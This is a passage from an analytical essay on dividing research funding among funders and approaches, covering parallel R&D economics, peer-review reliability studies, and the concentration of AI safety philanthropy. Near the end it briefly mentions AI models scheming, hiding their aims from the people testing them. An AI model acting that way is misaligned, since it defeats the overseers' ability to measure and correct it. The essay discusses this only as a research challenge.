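Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to the principle they propose. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down, so it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues more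 modestly that people are wrong to see the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, and this argument fits the results for the four cautious funders.

The historical objection is strong for ordinary research, where a bad project wastes little more than its grant, but weak for research that could cause a catastrophe, because a society may not survive to learn from it. Funders could reasonably allow any one of them to approve an ordinary project but require wider agreement for a dangerous one.

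### Paying for several approaches at once

Even a judge who makes no avoidable errors will not know which project will succeed. In the late 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied whether to develop rival designs side by side. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for doing so was clearest when the advance sought was large, nobody could be sure which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the complete system.

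Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through the numerical example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it completes only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

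| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson did not consider. Trying designs one after another is the cheapest strategy, and it remains the best unless saving a month is worth more than about $500,000. In Scherer's other calculations, a mixture of simultaneous and successive trials does better. When each trial has a 1 percent chance of success, dividing the trials into two rounds is much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round adds little profit.

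The advantage of a second prototype depends heavily on whether it succeeds or fails independently of the first. It costs $10 million and saves $50 million if it produces a good design that the first would have missed, so it must raise the chance of finding a good design by more than 20 percentage points to pay for itself. An independent second prototype raises that chance by 24 points, from 40 to 64 percent. If there is more than a one-in-six chance that the two designs are bound to succeed or fail together, perhaps because they use the same untried engine, the second prototype no longer saves money on average. It may still be worth building to save time.

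Backing the single best approach makes sense when the favorite is very likely to work, when a pilot costs nearly as much as the whole project, or when the alternatives would fail for the same reasons. Early rankings can change quickly. According to Scherer, the centrifuge method was considered one of the atomic bomb project's best prospects in December 1941, but the project dropped it in 1942.

### Different projects with a shared assumption

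Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If the projects are independent, at least one succeeds 65 percent of the time. Now suppose each project can work only if some assumption is true, which has a probability of 20 percent, and that the project then succeeds half the time. Each project still has a 10 percent chance, and the funder can still expect one success on average, but the chance of any success depends on how many different assumptions the projects rely on.

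| Assumptions behind the ten projects | Chance that at least one project succeeds |
|---|---|
| One, shared by all ten | 20% |
| Two, each shared by five projects | 35% |
| Five, each shared by two projects | 56% |
| Ten, one for each project | 65% |

If all the projects share one assumption, the funder gets no successes four times out of five and about five successes the rest of the time. Adding projects can't raise the chance of any success above 20 percent. The German chemists who all assumed that plants first make formaldehyde were in this position, even though their theories looked different.

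A funder who has identified the shared assumption may be able to test it first. If the ten projects cost $1 million each and a conclusive test also costs $1 million, testing first reduces the expected cost from $10 million to $3 million, because the funder starts the projects only if the assumption is true. In a preparadigmatic field, the hard part is usually noticing the assumption, since people rarely write down what everyone they know believes.

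Competition does not reliably lead researchers to diversify their projects. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two rivals who choose among projects and compete for a single prize. Similar projects have more strongly correlated results, and unusual ones cost more. The rivals choose projects that are too similar, because a researcher who picks a more distinct project also helps the other, who is then more often the only one to succeed.

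For example, suppose two researchers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's project has a 30 percent chance of success, and if both succeed, each researcher is equally likely to be first. If the projects always succeed or fail together, the problem is solved 30 percent of the time and each researcher's expected winnings are 0.15. If one researcher switches to an independent project, the problem is solved 51 percent of the time and each researcher's expected winnings rise to 0.255. The switch is worth 0.21 to society but only 0.105 to the researcher who makes it. If the independent project costs an extra 0.15, neither researcher will choose it, even though its benefit to society exceeds its extra cost.

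Two foundations that compete for credit have the same incentive to crowd together, while a sole funder, as in Kitcher's model, does not. But Scherer warns that a single organization running many trials may favor certain broad technical approaches, making the results more correlated. A sole funder therefore has better reasons to diversify, but may be less likely to notice if it has failed to do so.

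### Where the comparison with investing fails

People often call a set of research grants a portfolio. The term is a useful reminder that the grants' risks may be correlated, but diversifying research has a different purpose from diversifying investments. An investor adds up the returns on all the assets and diversifies to make the total steadier. In research on a single problem, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, often only the best result matters. If two projects then produce results worth x₁ and x₂, society gets max(x₁, x₂), not x₁ + x₂.

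Risk is attractive when only the best result counts. Suppose safe projects always produce a result worth 10, while risky ones produce a result worth 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Both are worth 10 on average, so a cautious investor would choose the safe ones. But if only the best of ten results counts, ten safe projects are worth 10 and ten independent risky ones are worth 65 on average. A funder that chose projects for their steady returns would give up most of that value.

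Even when the results of different projects do add to one another, a few projects usually produce much of the total. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48 to 93 percent of profits in the samples studied. To see how many projects are worth funding in such conditions, he simulated throwing darts at a board of 100 possible payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. Hitting the same payoff again earned nothing. The best number of throws was at least 100 if each cost $4,000 or less, and around 20 if each cost $8,000 or more.

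These numbers are partly due to luck. The average payoff on the boards was $7,032, so at $8,000 a throw the player should expect to lose money and shouldn't play. Yet the simulated players who made 20 throws came out $80,650 ahead on average, and Scherer acknowledges that those trials were lucky. An exact calculation with the same average payoff gives 57 throws at $4,000 and 16 at $6,000. If the average of 40 simulated experiments can be this misleading, a funder with one or two famous successes can't tell from its own record whether its strategy was good.

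Investors can estimate correlations from years of price data, but most research projects happen only once. A funder therefore has to judge correlations by asking what each project assumes and what single discovery would make several of them pointless.

Finally, the argument for risky research assumes that a failed project is worth zero because people can ignore its result, much as an investor who buys a share can lose no more than its price. That assumption fails when a result helps someone build a weapon. For research of that kind, a wider range of outcomes includes worse disasters as well as greater successes, and a success elsewhere in the portfolio does not undo the harm.

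## Evidence from real research funding

To apply the formulas for correlated error, a funder has to know how often its judges recognize a good project and how often they misjudge the same project. Researchers have often studied the first question, mostly in medicine, but have hardly studied the second.

### Would another panel choose the same projects?

In 2009, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded 620 of 2,705 ordinary project proposals. Panels of seven to 13 members scored the proposals, and those with high enough average scores won funding. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, tested how much the outcome depended on who sat on each panel. They repeatedly drew new sets of scores at random from the actual ones, so that some members' scores counted twice and others' not at all. Each time, they ranked the proposals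 again.

| Result with the redrawn scores | All proposals | Proposals that had really won |
|---|---|---|
| Always above the funding line | 255 | 255 |
| Sometimes above it | 788 | 365 |
| Never above it | 1,662 | 0 |

Only 255 of the 620 winners were therefore safe, while 423 of the losers could have won with a slightly different panel. "Sometimes" includes proposals that won funding in only a few draws as well as those that won in about half. On the other hand, panel members had usually heard the same two spokespeople discuss a proposal before they scored it, so Graves and colleagues expected two entirely separate panels to differ more.

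In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) compared four mock panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The panels had 42 experienced reviewers in total and judged applications from the same pool of 25. As at the NIH, three reviewers scored each application in advance, the panel discussed only the better-scoring half, and the members then gave final scores.

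Discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. One application got final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, where 10 is the best possible score and 90 the worst, and a fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels is uncertain.

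If discussion makes reviewers' scores converge, it makes a panel more like a single judge. A funder that wants independent judgments from a dozen reviewers should record their scores before they meet, and shouldn't treat agreement after a meeting as a sign that the panel is right.

Separate panels take up more of applicants' time if each requires its own proposal. Australian applicants reported spending a median of 22 working days on each proposal. Graves and colleagues estimated that applicants bore 85 percent of the total cost of the funding exercise, although they surveyed only 42 investigators. Five funders that accepted the same application form could collect five judgments without multiplying applicants' work.

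### Noise and shared error

In another mock review, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*) found no agreement among 43 reviewers of 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

However, all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that reviewers will seem to agree much less if they are compared only on strong proposals, much as judges who easily separate finalists from beginners may disagree about the finalists. With few reviews per proposal, estimated agreement can also be zero when true agreement is higher. In two sets of reviews that covered both weak and strong proposals, Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between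 proposals, at above 0.6. Earlier studies of unrestricted sets of proposals had estimated it at between 0.14 and 0.41 for a single review.

The largest recent study falls within that range. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k reviews has reliability

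kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

At the Research Council of Norway, ρ was 0.23 and applications had about 3.5 reviews each, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. The council would need 11 reviews per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

The formula can't detect errors that reviewers share. If they all overrate one school of thought, reliability goes up. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015), a study of a European fellowship program, reported high agreement, which could reflect good judgment or a shared bias.

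Choosing different reviewers might not reduce the noise much. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly, accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers did. Disagreement was also about 13 percent greater in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, as expected if fields without a shared paradigm have fewer agreed standards. But nearly all the data for that comparison come from one council, and an earlier Austrian study that used a different measure found reviews in the humanities to be the most reliable.

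Reviewers seem to be better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on those with the best scores. A funder that can afford only one proposal in ten has to choose among the strong applications, where its reviewers agree least.

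### Do better scores lead to better research?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it matters more whether the proposals they rate highly lead to better research. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that, on average, they do. Among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications, even after they controlled for the investigator's record.

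*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyzed the grants in that set that had scored in the top fifth and found that their scores were poor predictors of which would be productive. Two earlier studies at individual NIH institutes, one of over 400 renewals and the other of 1,492 grants, had found no correlation between scores and output. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* (2018) found almost no correlation among 117 Hungarian research groups. These results are compatible if reviewers can separate good proposals from poor ones but can't rank the good ones.

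All these studies leave out rejected proposals, most of which never became projects. In 2009, however, a US economic stimulus program funded some proposals that had missed the NIH's usual cutoff. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) describes a comparison at the NIH's heart institute between 165 of these grants and 458 that had made the cutoff. The two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars, though the stimulus grants were smaller, which may have helped them on that measure.

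Citations are also a poor measure of progress in a preparadigmatic field. If most of the field works on one approach, there are more researchers to cite papers on that approach, whether or not it is the right one.

### Novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas by running a real competition for research on endocrine disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 faculty members reviewed 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

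Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant pairs of reviewer and proposal. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, this is strong evidence that expertise made them harsher. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more flaws. A new approach that only its own specialists review might therefore do worse than one that outsiders review, even if the specialists are sympathetic to it.

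Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty, as the share of subject keyword pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Avin used this evidence to limit how far a simulated funder could see. It is weaker than the result on expertise because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. The analysis also used only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel projects really were less promising.

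### Risky projects

Novelty and risk are different. Marshall and Warren's bacterial explanation of ulcers was novel, but they could test it fairly directly. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) therefore measures the two separately in 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can apply to renew a grant at the end of a cycle, and about 45 percent of cycles led to a renewal. The paper compares the riskiest tenth of cycles with the safest tenth, controlling for the scientist's age, record, institution and field.

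| Sign of risk-taking in the grant's publications | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| A paper that later work cites without citing its predecessors | 11.1 points lower |
| Subjects new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Subjects that nobody else with a similar grant was studying | 4.0 points lower |

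The last row is especially relevant to the division of labor because it suggests that working on something different from one's colleagues makes renewal a little less likely. On most of the measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

These findings are correlations, and they rely on inferring risk from results. A wide gap between a scientist's best and worst papers may mean that the scientist gambled, or only that some of the work was poor, in which case the reviewers were right to hesitate. Gross and Bergstrom's theory predicts this ambiguity, since people who reward results can't easily tell an honest failure from a lack of effort. But the riskier grants that were renewed generally produced more papers that patents later cited. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the NIH had held riskier grants to too high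 a standard.

In contrast to the medical school's results, novelty made renewal more likely, but the two studies measured different kinds of novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the previous three years, so a scientist who had quickly joined a new fashion would score well. The medical school study counted only pairs that nobody had yet published. Reviewers may well like new ideas that are already visible but distrust those without followers. If so, a funder that asks for "innovative" proposals could attract many versions of the same recent idea.

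Scientists also adjust their plans before any reviewer sees them. In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, a rapid funding program, 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. The recipients are not a random sample of scientists, and people can easily overestimate how bold they would be, but the result suggests that studying submitted proposals will miss some of scientists' caution.

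### Supporting people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports individual scientists for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction, and gives those it drops time to find other money. In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 of its investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly depended on ordinary NIH grants. They estimated that the institute's support raised output by 39 percent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Its investigators also produced more papers that did unusually badly, as one would expect if they took more risks.

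The institute does not choose its investigators at random. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso matched the two groups on their earlier careers, but the selectors may have recognized promise that their records didn't show. The institute's scientists also received more money and prestige. The study supports giving some scientists this package, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from tolerating failure.

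It is also one of the better real examples of what a second funder can add. The institute used a different rule from the NIH, the dominant public agency, and supported work that the NIH's rule discouraged. The NIH could adopt the same rule, and it has created special awards for risky research, but in 2021 these made up only 1.4 percent of its awards of comparable type and 1.8 percent of the money.

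### Few large grants or many small ones

Studies of "concentrated funding" nearly always measure how many scientists receive the money, not how many funders give it. Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on concentration among recipients. Of the 19 empirical studies of grant size and performance, 17 found that larger grants brought no benefit, worse performance, or returns that leveled off or diminished beyond some point. The other two found benefits but did not check whether those benefits leveled off.

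At the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, funding above about $300,000 was associated with only modest gains in a laboratory's output, and output fell when funding exceeded about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million per grant. In South Africa, researchers who held prestigious state-funded chairs published somewhat more than similar colleagues without them, but each extra publication cost 22 times as much.

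In 2023, Ryosuke Ohniwa, Kunio Takeyasu and Aiko Hibino reported similar results for Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences since 1991. They counted how often grantees published on topics that were just emerging. Scientists with larger grants did so more often, but grants of less than 5 million yen a year produced the most such work per yen.

This is fairly good evidence for diminishing returns, the feature of Kitcher's simplest model that makes it worthwhile to divide a field. It does not rule out critical-mass effects, since very small grants also seem to perform badly and one Japanese study of large research centers found gains in four of eight fields. Most of this research is observational, concerns biomedicine in North America, and uses publication or citation counts. An average over thousands of papers is also weak evidence about where rare breakthroughs come from.

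Two studies in the review looked more directly at the number of funders. One found that papers with a more varied set of funders had more citations, although papers with more funding sources per author had fewer. The other found that the number of sources hardly predicted citations. Neither study can settle whether several funders are better for a field, because a strong laboratory attracts several sponsors, and those sponsors may all have wanted the same research.

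### Communities that depend on a few people

In 2019, Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans looked for shared error by comparing 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect gene activity with a large set of standardized experiments. Claims that had appeared only once matched the experiments 19 percent more often than chance, while widely supported claims matched 45 percent more often. Agreement was therefore informative, but less so when it came from a centralized community, in which the same people kept collaborating. Claims held up best when separate teams had reached them by different methods.

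This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effective number of independent judgments in a real field. Ten papers by overlapping teams provided less evidence than ten by independent teams would have. But the standardized experiments have errors too and used particular cell lines, so a published claim isn't necessarily false if it doesn't match their results. Centralization here refers to who worked with whom, not to how many funders paid for the work.

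In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leaders lived. They report that after a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the leader published about 8 percent more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

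Few of the leaders had been able to block other people's grants or papers. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. They were also less likely to enter fields where the leader's collaborators were close-knit or had influence over journals and funding. The state of a field is unlikely to explain these results, because it has little to do with the timing of an early death. But the opening for outsiders doesn't prove that the field had been wrong before.

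A dominant funder could similarly discourage outsiders, even without rejecting them, if outsiders assume that its staff have already made up their minds. This is an inference from these results, and a funder could test it by asking people in neighboring fields why they never applied.

### The amyloid hypothesis

People who accuse a field of collectively backing the wrong theory most often cite Alzheimer's research. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain. The hypothesis came to dominate the search for treatments, and for more than two decades drugs aimed at amyloid repeatedly failed to help patients.

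Critics consider this a costly failure to diversify. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news outlet, on interviews with more than two dozen researchers who worked on other explanations for Alzheimer's, such as infection or inflammation. They said that their grant applications and papers were rejected and that investors would not back them. Governments, charities and competing drug companies all paid for Alzheimer's research, but they relied on overlapping groups of experts. If the researchers' account is right, this is a clear case of many funders making few independent judgments.

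Defenders reply that the field followed the best evidence. Rare mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid cause early-onset Alzheimer's, and a variant that reduces amyloid production protects against the disease. Defenders argue that the early drugs failed because they removed too little amyloid or because patients took them too late. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, published in 2023, the antibody lecanemab cleared amyloid and slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed the disease. If funders had turned away from amyloid after the first failures, these drugs might have arrived later or not at all.

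The genetic evidence makes it hard to argue that the amyloid hypothesis was simply a mistake. But lecanemab's benefit is small. The treated group ended the trial 0.45 points better off than the placebo group on an 18-point scale, and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors still disagree about whether most patients would notice the difference. Because the drug leaves most of the decline in place, there was good reason to work on other treatments too, even if amyloid does start the disease. As in Kitcher's account of continental drift, whether the leading theory is correct does not by itself determine how many people should work on it.

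The rejected grants are weaker evidence than they seem. Every field turns down most proposals, and interviews with disappointed applicants can't establish that their ideas would have worked. Judging whether the field diversified too little would require knowing what the unfunded research would have found.

### Which assumptions hold up

The evidence supports two common assumptions of the models fairly well. Funding usually has diminishing returns, at least when output is measured by the number of papers, and individual judgments of good proposals are noisy enough that averaging several helps. The evidence also gives reasonable support to Avin's assumption that funders have trouble with very unfamiliar projects, but less to his assumption that such projects are as likely to be valuable as familiar ones.

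Other assumptions rest on almost no data. Nobody has mapped a real epistemic landscape that includes the projects no one tried, so the shapes of the models' landscapes remain guesses. The studies of how panels treat risk do not show whether funders free-ride on one another's experiments. Nobody has shown that real scientists abandon a method after bad results the way Zollman's simulated scientists do.

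Above all, none of these studies compares fields that have one funder with similar fields that have several, or measures how strongly the errors of separate funders correlate. A few foundations could feasibly measure that correlation by scoring the same proposals without seeing one another's scores, funding a random sample that included some proposals they all disliked, and comparing the scores with the results years later. In a young field, they would first have to agree on what counts as a good result.

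## What the models imply for AI safety as a young field

AI safety research tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Its best-known branch is alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside AI companies. The dominant philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

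### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders and estimates what each gives. (Manifund is itself a small funder.) The version of November 1, 2026 has these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
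| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | 17 | 53 |

Thirteen funders sounds like a lot, but one of them expects to give more than the other twelve combined. The effective number of funders takes this into account. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the money, it is

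1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

The effective number of funders is 5 when five funders are equal in size and 1 when there is only one. For the five largest funders in each year, it is about 1.7 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. Counting all 13 funders raises the 2026 figure only to 3.0.

Many of the amounts are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had published no list of them by November. If it gave nothing, the effective number for the five largest would fall to 2.0. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that no longer exists, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare.

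It is also unclear how much of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for AI. Manifund says the money is for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts biosecurity separately. It puts this AI portfolio at $351 million in 2025. The table's figure of $409 million is higher, and is the sum of two of Coefficient Giving's public funds.

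The list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Governments are a substantial second source of money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants since 2005, attributes $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute. It also suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful because the dataset itemizes only about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

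### From funders to judgments

Some of the money listed under different names in the table comes from the same people. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and is one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's original donor, also contributes to both. Coefficient Giving has also given $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders.

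This kind of overlap reduces the number of separate funding sources more than the number of separate judgments. Part-time evaluators outside Coefficient Giving decide what the SFF recommends, so different people judge how to use Moskovitz's money there. The reverse also happens, when a donor keeps their money separate but takes advice from the same people. Coefficient Giving is advising dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026).

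Even people who never advise one another may think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a tight circle of donors, mostly with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Funders and researchers share offices, friends and homes in a few cities, and research gathers around a few clusters. (Transformer is a news outlet whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

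The formula for correlated judges can be extended to funders of unequal size. Let H be the sum of the squared shares and r the correlation between any two funders' errors. An average of their judgments, weighted by money, is then as accurate as

1/(H + r(1 − H))

independent judgments. If r is zero, this is simply the effective number of funders. If r is 0.5, the figure for 2026 falls from 2.4 to 1.4. Nobody has measured r for these funders, but with so much shared background it is unlikely to be near zero.

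People within a large funder can also judge grants differently. Coefficient Giving has 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If those 43 people disagreed and could act on their disagreements, the formula would understate the variety of judgment in the field.

### How far the field is preparadigmatic

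Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* notes that people in AI safety often call their field preparadigmatic, but that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it pursues goals.

Recent papers disagree about what alignment means and whether achieving it would be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended uses, and that aligned systems could still harm society. If this is right, a researcher who perfects a training method has solved the wrong problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats "alignment" as a term shared by subfields that differ in motivation and scope. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which surveys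 one part of the literature, found 32 papers that define alignment as keeping a system within safety constraints. These papers often used standards inherited from earlier datasets that nobody had systematically checked.

Standards of proof are unsettled too. AI developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that these depart from many basic methods engineers use for other dangerous systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes eight principles for judging alignment research and tests a scoring guide on eight papers. Agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This suggests people can agree on whether a study was careful, though eight papers is a small test and a careful study may still address the wrong question.

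Others think the field has largely settled into steady work. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. The post, which is presented as a set of intuitions, predicts that further progress will come from many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. The publication record is consistent with this view. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The technique, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, is now standard practice in machine learning.

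But normal-looking work can coexist with deep disagreement about whether it is enough. In June 2026, researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They plan a portfolio of neglected approaches. AI safety is probably best described as a field of several small paradigms, with no agreement on how much each contributes to the main goal. If so, a funder can use ordinary expert review to compare projects within an approach, but not to divide money between approaches.

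### Checking the models' assumptions

Kitcher's chemists, the scientists in landscape models and Hong and Page's problem solvers can all recognize success. AI safety researchers can recognize it for narrow goals, such as making a model harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions, but not yet for the larger goal of keeping much more capable systems safe. Windows on Theory points out that if models began to scheme, that is, to hide their aims from the people testing them, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

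Researchers also disagree about whether finished work was a success. Many would count learning from human feedback among the field's main achievements, but *What just happened?*, a post by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that this work helped produce ChatGPT and so sped up the race to build more powerful AI. A funder who paid for that research in 2017 would now get opposite verdicts from different experts. As in Kitcher's model of rival theories, both camps can consider themselves vindicated, which weakens any argument that relies on grantmakers' track records.

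The bandit models require only that trials be informative. AI safety meets this requirement better than it did ten years ago, when the field had no capable systems to test. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Others, such as the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear there isn't enough time.

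A test on today's systems may also reveal little about tomorrow's. Suppose a method that would keep working on far more capable systems passes such a test 90 percent of the time, and one that would later fail passes 80 percent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the method will last by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Ten independent passes multiply them by about 3.2, while a single failure halves them. Researchers can therefore have plenty of data and still be nearly as uncertain as before about what matters most, which is whether a method will last. Zollman's communities settle too early when differences are small and evidence is weak, so the danger he described is more relevant to AI safety than to a field with large, clear trials.

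Nobody knows the return functions. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty, and attributes much of the wide variation in experts' views to disagreement about which level is right. It notes that a problem about as hard as the Apollo program, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, would justify a huge increase in funding. If alignment is easy, refining current methods should be enough. If it is very hard, the same work may have almost no chance of success however many people do it, and only a new theory would help. Two methods that each work at a different level of difficulty would fit Kitcher's simplifying assumption that they never both succeed. In his model, this strengthens the case for dividing the field.

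The space of possible projects seems large compared with the workforce. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* suggests that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them. Avin's lottery did better than choosing projects by visible merit under these conditions. But some areas may be empty for good reason, and a funder's list of gaps reflects its own view of the problem.

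AI systems now do a growing share of research, which changes this ratio. With the earlier numbers for Kitcher's model, the best split moves from 13–7 for 20 researchers to 53–47 for 100. If AI multiplies the work done on each approach, the case for an even division becomes stronger, but only if AI helps all approaches about equally. It will probably help most where a computer can score the results, so conceptual work could fall further behind. If researchers all use a few similar AI models to choose their experiments, their errors may also become more correlated.

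The need for a critical mass varies widely within AI safety. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, divided $132,000 among eight applicants in its first round, while Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. Experiments on large models need expensive computing and highly paid engineers, whereas theory mostly needs people and time. Sakamoto's argument for small, steady grants therefore applies to theory but not to experiments on large models.

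Finally, most of the models leave out projects that do harm, and in AI safety a grant can speed up dangerous capabilities. *What just happened?* traces ChatGPT back through InstructGPT, an OpenAI system, to safety-motivated work on human feedback. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without the technique. In response, *What just happened?* cites OpenAI's finding that its testers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained without it. This shows that the technique mattered for the product, but it doesn't establish whether the product's early arrival was bad, and the post doesn't confidently claim that it was.

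### The case for concentrated expert grantmaking

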